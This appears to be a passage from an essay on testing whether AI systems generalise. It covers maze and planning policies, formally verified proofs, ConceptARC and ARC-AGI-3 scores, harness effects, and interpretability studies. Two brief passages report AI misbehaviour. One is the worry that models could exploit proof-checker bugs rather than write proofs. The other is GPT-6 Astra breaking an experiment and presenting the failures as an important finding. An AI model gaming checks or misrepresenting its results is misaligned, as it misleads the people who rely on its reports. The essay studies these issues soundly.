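There are also exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of small pictures and for a collection of tissue images. The copy of DT-Net that did best on large mazes without loops did not do best on mazes with loops. The order of the leading language models also depends on the kind of problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

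A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. If one policy does better than another on harder problems, it will probably also do better on average on related problems, provided that nobody chooses those problems to defeat it.

### Proofs that need no trust in the prover

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. Few unseen problems are harder, but solving this one does not by itself show that a system can be trusted with almost anything easier.

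But mathematicians did not have to trust Claude to accept the proof, because its roughly 17 million lines are in a formal language called Lean, which a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also found that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had tampered with the definitions.

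The checkers themselves could have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not seen a model do this unprompted, but wrote a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. This guarantee is relative to standard set theory and covers every possible input, including one from a hostile author, while nobody has a worst-case guarantee for KataGo.

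With a checker like this, the policy's failure rate hardly matters. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 3,000 independent attempts, and the checker rejects the faulty ones. Without a checker, someone who accepted the model's first attempt would almost certainly have a faulty proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Alpöge and Claude could solve an extremely hard problem, but we would need other evidence to rely on Claude's unchecked answers.

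### Work that no program can check

In the same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six recent models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had about as much background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it limited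 their output length so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

There were only eleven tasks, and the models failed all of them partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues removed one that involved making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

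Results on practical work are also changing quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a larger test, in which human judges compare AI agents' work on real freelance projects with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of the projects. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the test first came out, though a better harness may explain part of the improvement.

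Someone who accepts the fifth premise could reply that proving theorems and designing graphics involve different principles, so failing at one doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the other. That is fair if the claim is only that the model has learned to prove theorems, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the model has learned to reason well in general, because noticing a broken experiment is part of reasoning well.

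## Evidence that separates a general principle from its rivals

A perfect score on harder problems usually fits several rules. To choose between two of them, a tester needs a result that is likely if the policy follows one rule and unlikely if it follows the other. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one rule by dividing the result's probability under that rule by its probability under the other.

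The policy that solved all of a thousand hundred-room floors may search properly, or it may only follow the right-hand wall, which can fail on a floor with a ring of rooms. If the program puts a ring on one large floor in 10,000 and a wall-follower always fails there, the wall-follower would still have a 90 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A policy that searches properly but occasionally slips might have a 99 per cent chance. A perfect score is then 1.1 times as likely under proper search as under wall-following (0.99/0.90). Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the test should now give proper search a probability of 52 per cent.

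Now suppose the tester draws ten nine-room floors, each with a ring. On floors this small, the exit often lies along the wall the policy is following. If a wall-follower solves 74 per cent of them, its chance of solving all ten is 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05. If proper search again has a 99 per cent chance, the ratio is about 20. A perfect score then raises the probability of proper search from 50 to 95 per cent, which makes it much stronger evidence than a perfect score on a thousand hard floors.

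The philosopher Deborah Mayo develops a related account of evidence in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if it fits the result and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. If wall-following is the only alternative, the thousand large floors had a 10 per cent chance of exposing it and the ten small ones had a 95 per cent chance.

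Mayo asks how reliably the whole procedure would have detected an error. Mayo does not think likelihood ratios are enough, because after any result someone can invent a rival, like quus, that makes the result certain, while proper search gives it only a 99 per cent chance. Mayo's standard is demanding, since a claim can be false in ways nobody has thought of. In practice, a tester can show that a test would reliably have detected a particular fault, such as failing on rings, but not every possible fault.

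### Changing one property at a time

Behavioural tests are the easiest to run because they require only more problems with known answers. Knutson and colleagues moved the start position while keeping the mazes small and free of loops, and found that DT-Net depended on the start being at a dead end. If they had added loops at the same time, they could not have told which change caused the failures.

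A tester who examines ten properties by changing one at a time needs ten tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But the ten tests would miss a policy that copes with each change separately and fails when two occur together, which may happen. Testing every pair as well would add 45 tests.

Some changes to a problem leave its answer the same, such as new names in a story or new colours in a picture. A policy that relies on those details will fail, but one that recognises the original problem can still recall the answer. Other changes make the old answer wrong, such as the altered knights-and-knaves puzzles or the false rules of arithmetic in the Oracle Performance Gap study. A policy that recalls the old answer would fail these tests, so it is useful to run both kinds. The changed problems should also include some that are easy but unusual, such as 99,999 + 1 for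 a policy that adds.

### Five distances from a training problem

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a series of such tests for programming. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 64 competition problems with Python solutions, then gave it five tests, each further from the training problems than the last. The first test repeats the original problems. The second requires solutions to them in C++. The third also gives the problems a new story, but keeps the same inputs, outputs and solution. The fourth uses different problems that call for the same family of algorithms. The fifth uses recent problems chosen without regard to the originals.

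Training longer tends to improve both recall and transfer, which makes methods hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared versions of the model that did equally well on the original problems. These are the percentages of problems solved, on average, at the first attempt:

| Test problems | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
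| The originals | 26 | 61 | 60 |
| In another programming language | 24 | 41 | 54 |
| With a new story as well | 29 | 31 | 38 |
| Different, same family of algorithms | 24 | 19 | 33 |
| Chosen independently | 22 | 22 | 35 |

A test on the original problems could not distinguish the two trained versions. When the story changed but the required program stayed the same, the version trained by imitation lost nearly all of its gain. The errors help explain why. On the original problems, both versions chose the wrong kind of algorithm much less often than the untrained model. On the retold problems, the version trained by imitation chose wrongly about as often as before training. It had apparently learned to connect a particular wording with an algorithm.

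Scores are easier to compare across columns than down them, because the more distant problems were also harder on average. Reinforcement learning's advantage on the last two rows disappeared when the researchers used 256 training problems instead of 64. None of the models came close to a perfect score, but the same series of problems could be used to test a policy that did. If it had learned the principle behind each problem, a new story should not change its score.

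Zhang and colleagues also gave the untrained model a worked example in its instructions instead of training it. With the matching original as the example, it solved 63 per cent of the retold problems. It solved only 17 per cent of the different problems from the same family, fewer than it solved with no example. A policy that succeeds on retold problems can therefore solve a problem when its story changes, but it may still depend on having a solution to copy.

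### Starting from other positions

In most tests, a policy begins at the official starting position and is tested only on the positions that its own moves lead to. This hid the bad habit of Suau and colleagues' maze agents until ice pushed them off their usual path. Researchers in AI planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, have a systematic way to test policies off their usual paths.

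Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *On Picking Good Policies*, make random moves within each task to collect further positions, then run the policy from those. They call a position *s* a bug if

$$\text{cost}_\pi(s) > h^*(s),$$

where the left side is the cost of the policy's route to the goal, or infinity if it never arrives, and *h*\* is the cost of the cheapest possible route. Both a failure on a solvable position and an unnecessarily long route count as bugs. Finding the cheapest route may be very hard, but the testing software does not have to. It keeps an upper limit on the cost from each position, lowers the limits by comparing positions with each other, and reports a bug when the policy's cost is above the limit.

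The researchers trained neural networks on small tasks from ten planning domains and tested them on larger ones. They then looked only at tasks that all the policies being compared had solved from the official start. On those tasks, the policies they had selected using this method solved 98 per cent of the extra positions in Transport, a delivery domain. They solved 84 per cent in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, and only 27 per cent in Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches.

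These figures overstate the failures, because random moves can lead to positions with no solution. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The software confirmed bugs in only about 4 per cent of the Childsnack positions. In the lift domain Miconic, the policies reached the goal from every extra position but took a longer route than necessary from at least 47 per cent of them.

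The method can also help developers choose between policies. Eisenhut and colleagues compared the policies it selected with those that solved the most test tasks from the official start. The policies selected by the method solved more of the extra positions in six domains and fewer in two. The quick tests used during selection took up to two minutes per task, while the thorough tests could take up to twelve hours per task. Even the thorough tests cover only positions that the random moves reached.

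### Ten test grids for one rule

Varying the problem also works when the solver has to discover the rule. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) examined a program that had come second in an ARC competition. The researchers wrote new puzzles about the same ideas as some it had solved. It solved 29 per cent of the new ones about top and bottom, and 8 per cent of those about moving things to a boundary.

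*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) extended this to 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. A shortcut that solves one puzzle is unlikely to solve most of the ten for that concept. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues later wrote a program that generates such puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test grids (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026).

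The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. If it had either found the right rule for each puzzle or missed it completely, the two figures would be about equal. If its chance of solving each grid had been an independent 63 per cent, its overall accuracy, it would have solved all ten in only 1 per cent of the puzzles. The model seems to have had a dependable rule for some puzzles, but for many others it seems to have had a rule that worked on only some grids, or a good rule that it applied unreliably.

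Part of the difficulty may be that three examples fit too many rules. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that the examples made the intended rule clear to a person, but a network may find other rules that fit. When they trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58 per cent.

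### Rules that models state

A language model can describe its rule as well as apply it, so researchers can compare the description with the intended principle. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three 2025 models for both a rule and an answer on each of the 480 test grids of ConceptARC. The models received each grid as a table of numbers that stood for colours. The researchers sorted the stated rules into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples.

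OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 per cent people got in an earlier study. But about 27 per cent of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. That share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's stated rule was to find the rarest colour codes, put them in order and return the second smallest. If the row is 2, 5, 7, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 7, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule is a shortcut because it depends on the size of the codes, which are arbitrary. A tester can use a stated rule like this to decide which change to try next, but can't do so from a score alone.

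The comparison with people is uneven because they saw pictures instead of numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with right answers. Classifying the rules also takes judgement. When four researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of researchers agreed on about 85 per cent of them on average. A model's stated rule could also change between attempts. Across three runs on the same puzzles, the rule fell into the same class every time in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases, so a stated rule is better evidence about one attempt than about a fixed policy.

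The rules that models state can also show that a score understates their understanding. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the grids but got only 29 per cent right. Gemini stated it for 24 per cent and got 6 per cent right. The models often seem to have understood the idea but misread the picture or filled in the new grid wrongly.

Beger and colleagues found that a model's answer agreed with its stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked. That rules out many careless descriptions, but a model could still reach an answer in one way and then write down a different rule that fits it. Nwadike and colleagues therefore recommend judging written reasoning both by whether its steps are valid and by whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

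*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation didn't match its computation. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying.

When a model describes the rule it uses, an unintended rule is stronger evidence than the intended one, because a model that uses the principle is unlikely to describe something stranger, while one that uses a shortcut may well repeat the textbook explanation.

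### A network that memorised first

Researchers can examine the network itself instead of relying on statements. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right while failing on the others, as a lookup table would. Thousands of training steps later, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

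From the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was computing. It places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours, and adds numbers by adding angles. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, by the school identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

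The network then scores each possible answer *c* by roughly cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right remainder. With a single value of *k*, the right answer would score 1, but some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

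The match between this formula and the network's weights could be a coincidence, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's calculations. Its performance collapsed without the five frequencies, but it still worked when they removed everything else. They repeated such measurements throughout training and found that the new method grew for a long time before the test score improved, and that the stored answers faded later. For much of its training, the network already contained most of a general method while it was still failing its test.

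A lookup table would almost certainly not produce this structure, so the structure is very strong evidence against memorisation. Nwadike and colleagues class grokking as a kind of "comprehension" and not as reasoning, but the rule is general over its domain either way. Because that domain has only 12,769 pairs, which can all be tested in a moment, inspecting the network adds an explanation more than a guarantee. Each inspection also covers only one network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks with a slightly different design solve the same task by a different procedure.

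### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a harder case because nobody can list all its levels. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning and updates its internal state several times before each move. Nobody programmed it to plan. It might look ahead, or it might have learned moves that usually work for common arrangements of boxes.

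*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the network's success rate rose by 4.7 per cent when researchers showed it the first position ten times before letting it move. This suggests that the network does not rely only on fixed reactions, because a policy that did would gain little from the extra time.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for plans with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict where the agent would walk and which way it would push the boxes. Their predictions improved while the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, so it seemed to be refining a plan. Because a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information, the researchers also changed the internal signals to represent a different route, and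 the agent usually took that route. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that plans influence the agent's actions, and used its findings to make a network built for 10-by-10 levels work on larger ones.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further by describing part of the planning method. Some of the network's channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the level, represent pushing a box in a particular direction. The network extends chains of these moves forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a chain hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route replace it.

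This is strong evidence against a policy made of fixed reactions. It is weaker evidence that the agent can solve every level, because a planner may look only a limited distance ahead or abandon the right route too early. The description also covers only part of the network, and the rest could contain habits that determine the agent's moves in unusual positions. To check, researchers would have to derive a prediction from the method, such as that the chains should never meet on a particular level, and then run the agent on that level.

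### Structure that may not be in use

A model's internal representations can be well organised even when its behaviour is unreliable. Mondorf and colleagues measured whether Qwen3.5-27B represents two puzzles more similarly when both require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. In the middle of the network, puzzles that shared an operation were represented more similarly than puzzles that didn't 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure hardly fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

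The model evidently represents the type of operation a puzzle requires, yet it solved all ten grids in only 23 per cent of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is a correlation, since they did not test whether changing the representations changed the answers.

Correlations of this kind may still give a useful warning. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how much each internal channel of an image classifier contributed to its decision. They compared the pattern for each test picture with the average pattern for the same class in training. The further the patterns drifted, the larger the gap between training and test performance, with correlations mostly above 0.8. A developer could check for such drift in a policy that has not yet made any mistakes, though the measure does not identify the rule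 behind the decisions.

### Plans with a proof for every size

A proof can cover problems that nobody will ever test. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) states what such a proof must show in classical planning, where every action has a known effect. A policy solves every problem in a possibly infinite collection exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic. A closed policy has a move in every unsolved position it can reach, a safe policy never reaches a position from which the goal is impossible, and an acyclic policy never returns to an earlier position. Each problem has finitely many positions, so a policy with all three properties must reach the goal. A wall-follower that circles a ring forever is closed and safe but not acyclic.

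In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a planning program and a proof in Lean, a formal language for proofs. In one domain, Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once. The program picks up every spanner on the way and uses a different one for each nut.

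The argument for its correctness does not depend on the length of the path. If the worker has collected every spanner up to one location, and collects those at the next, the same is true there, so the worker reaches the gate with all of them. There are at least as many spanners as nuts. Tightening a nut uses up one spanner and leaves one nut fewer, so the spanners cannot run out first. In general, the theorem for a program called solve is

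$$\text{for all } s, g:\ \text{valid}(s,g) \Rightarrow \text{solve}(s,g) \text{ is executable from } s \text{ and achieves } g,$$

where *s* is the starting state and *g* the goal. Lean accepted such proofs for 12 of 13 domains. Producing a program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes. One of the twelve was Rovers, for which the group's earlier work had no proof by hand.

The exception was Transport. Its program solved every problem in the easy and medium test sets of a 2023 planning competition, but the model could not find a proof that the program solves all Transport problems. The program may still do so, but its perfect score on these tests is not enough to show it.

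People had to write down which problems count as valid and which facts stay true throughout a plan, and the model started from strategies that Stein and colleagues had already checked. The definition of a valid problem matters most, because the guarantee covers only valid problems. In Spanner, a valid problem must have at least as many spanners as nuts and a path with no loops. The software prevented the model from altering the theorem or adding unproved assumptions.

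These proofs are about the programs, which people can read line by line, not the language model that wrote them. The model might still fail if asked to plan directly. For a task with a precise description, a developer can avoid relying on the model's own planning by asking it for a program and using only that.

### Guarantees for a small network

Proving things about a network's own answers is much harder. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copy whatever receives the most attention. The researchers used this explanation to prove that the networks' accuracy must be above a certain level:

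| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 64⁴ possible inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use most of the explanation of how it works | 70.2% | 2 million |

Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the number of inputs by 64. The shorter proofs avoid running every input but give a weaker guarantee, because they have to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. In practice, small irregularities in different parts of a network mostly cancel out. When Gross and colleagues could not explain why, the worst case they had to allow for was sometimes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They expect this to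 be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

A guaranteed accuracy of 95 per cent is also an average, so it would not show that a network has learned to find the largest number. These networks do make occasional mistakes, and the explanation suggests where to look for them. The copying step is clean only for numbers above about 6, so it may go wrong when all four numbers are smaller than 7. Only about one random input in 7,000 meets that condition, but there are just 2,401 (7⁴) such inputs, and a tester could run them all.

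## Near-perfect scores on the private games of ARC-AGI-3

Leading language models are far too large for proofs of this kind, so most of what people know about them comes from test scores. In 2026 their scores reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark meant to measure how well a system learns something new. Most of its games are private and harder than the public ones, so the five premises apply to these results fairly directly.

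### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded. Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. In both versions, the solver gets all the evidence at the start. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, in which the player has to find the evidence by playing a game.

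The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and 55 are fully private. The foundation uses the semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet and reserves the fully private ones for its competition. According to the paper, the private games are significantly harder for both people and AI, and deliberately out-of-distribution relative to the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private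 ones, which fits this description. Ordinary people can still finish even the private games, since the foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it.

The designers also avoided the main weakness of the test that DT-Net passed, where the mazes only got larger. They treated a game that only scales up one mechanic as a design mistake. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

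### What 99.95 per cent means

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level, let *h* be roughly the median number of actions among people who finished it on their first encounter with the game, and let *a* be the model's number. The model's score for the level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last makes up a third of the total. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

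A model that does not finish every level must miss at least the last level of one game. In a game with ten levels, that level is worth 18 per cent of the game's score, so missing it would lower the average over 55 games by 0.33 points. A model that scores 99.95 per cent must therefore have finished every level of every game.

A model can get full marks without matching people's efficiency on every level, because extra efficiency on one level can make up for inefficiency on another. Under the paper's formula, a model that is at least 15 per cent more efficient than people on the first four levels of a five-level game can use two-thirds more actions than they do on the fifth and still get full marks.

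### From under 1 per cent to 100

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with an adapter from its provider, a harness that uses the provider's own memory features. The same model scored 70.3 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness.

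| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness used for each score. The 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably came from an adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2 per cent as its standard score.

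When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many reports, including TNW's, compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

### What the model may remember between moves

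Some language models write out private reasoning before each answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how the standard harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

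OpenAI argued that this setup tests its models under conditions they were not trained for and do not face in its products. When it kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The model also produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize wanted a neutral harness for fairness between companies, and because people who design a harness for particular games can put their own understanding into it. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without such a harness and 97.1 per cent with it, but on another game it scored 0.0 per cent either way.

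This problem is especially easy to see in the public games. The foundation released a harness that gets 100 per cent on all of them by replaying recordings of human players. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a more serious attempt, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reached 99 per cent without changing the models, but they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

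OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that the settings and costs were clearly stated. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

The adapter arguably comes closer to how people took the test, since a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. The standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes, which may matter in its own right. In both cases, the policy under test is the model together with its harness, and the choice of harness can affect the score more than how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to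 "none", compared with 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and maximum effort. A developer who relies on the higher score has to give the deployed model the same kind of memory.

### Colour codes that nobody had mentioned

Before ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had found signs that models had learned too much about its puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model received each grid as a table of numbers. The instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colours the numbers stood for, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

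The numbering is arbitrary, so the model could hardly have deduced it. The worry is that the private puzzles resembled the public ones so closely that the model could solve them through practice on similar puzzles instead of reasoning about new ones. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a developer could have a model write more puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, the model would have practised on many puzzles close to any new one in the private set. This doesn't mean that the test puzzles had leaked, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, describes its fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

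The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. The colour codes are good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. They are much weaker evidence of training on millions of similar puzzles, because Gemini could have learned the codes from ARC's public puzzles and discussions of them, which are easy to find online. The codes also don't show how many points this familiarity added, and the paper gives no estimate.

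ARC-AGI-3 reduces the risk in two ways. It has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Its private games are also less like the public ones. ARC Prize mentions a competition entrant who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

But a developer can produce thousands of similar games without access to the private ones. Software can check whether a player has won, so the same cycle of generating, solving and training would work. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it tests commercial models from the outside and can't tell from their scores whether a company trained on such games.

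GPT-6 Astra's efficiency doesn't settle the question either. With maximum effort and the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The people who set that baseline were playing each game for the first time, without special preparation. Someone who was no better at learning but had already played a thousand similar games would probably beat them too.

Such practice might still teach a real skill, but one that does not extend far beyond this kind of game. A test could keep the same demands and change the format, for example by using a hexagonal board or describing each state in words. The scores of a model that relied on practice with square grids of colours should then fall more than those of a model with a broader ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

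### Secret games and stored answers

The first premise, that the test problems were not in the training data, is probably true here. The games are secret, and there is no public evidence of a leak. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk for the semi-private set, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its provider's servers, and it sets conditions on how this data is handled. Between July and November it published ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 model releases from eight companies, so these 55 games have been exposed and reused a good deal.

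One check would be to run GPT-6.2 Astra on the 55 fully private games, which companies have had fewer chances to see, but this would make those games less secret. A better check would be to build new games to the same standards and see whether the score falls.

ARC Prize explicitly relied on the second premise when it began to publish verified scores, writing that testing on new tasks "ensures that systems are truly demonstrating general reasoning capabilities" and not memorising examples. That is too strong as a general claim, because policies can copy from similar examples or combine fragments of them. In these games, however, copying from anything familiar is difficult. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both of these earlier models kept mistaking games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout,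 in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and scored zero.

Later models may be better at choosing what to reuse from other games. Testers could check this with pairs of games that look alike but work differently. If a model succeeds on the first game and then keeps trying that game's rules on the second after they have failed, it is relying on the resemblance.

### Wrong theories that win a level

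For ARC-AGI-3, the third premise is harder to assess than for mazes, because every game has its own rules. The general principle would have to be a way of discovering rules and goals by acting, and then using them to plan. One narrower method is to try actions until something works, but the scoring penalises this heavily. ARC Prize reports that Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people on average. A perfect score is therefore much stronger evidence against blind search than it would be if the score depended only on finishing.

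The levels also expose some mistaken theories. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, and the model never recovered from its mistake. A model that finishes all the levels must have a theory that works on all of them, or one that it can repair in time. But a mistake that doesn't matter on the last level goes unnoticed, because there is no later level to expose it. Adding a level to games that a model has already finished would be an easy way to look for such mistakes.

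Near-perfect scores on these games don't rule out a method that works only in predictable worlds. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics, so an action in a given state always has the same result. A policy could observe each action once, record its effect as an exact rule, never revise that rule, and still complete every level by planning carefully. It would do badly if a door opened only four times out of five, because its rule would be wrong whichever result it saw first. Testing the policy on a single game altered in this way could reveal that it depends on predictability.

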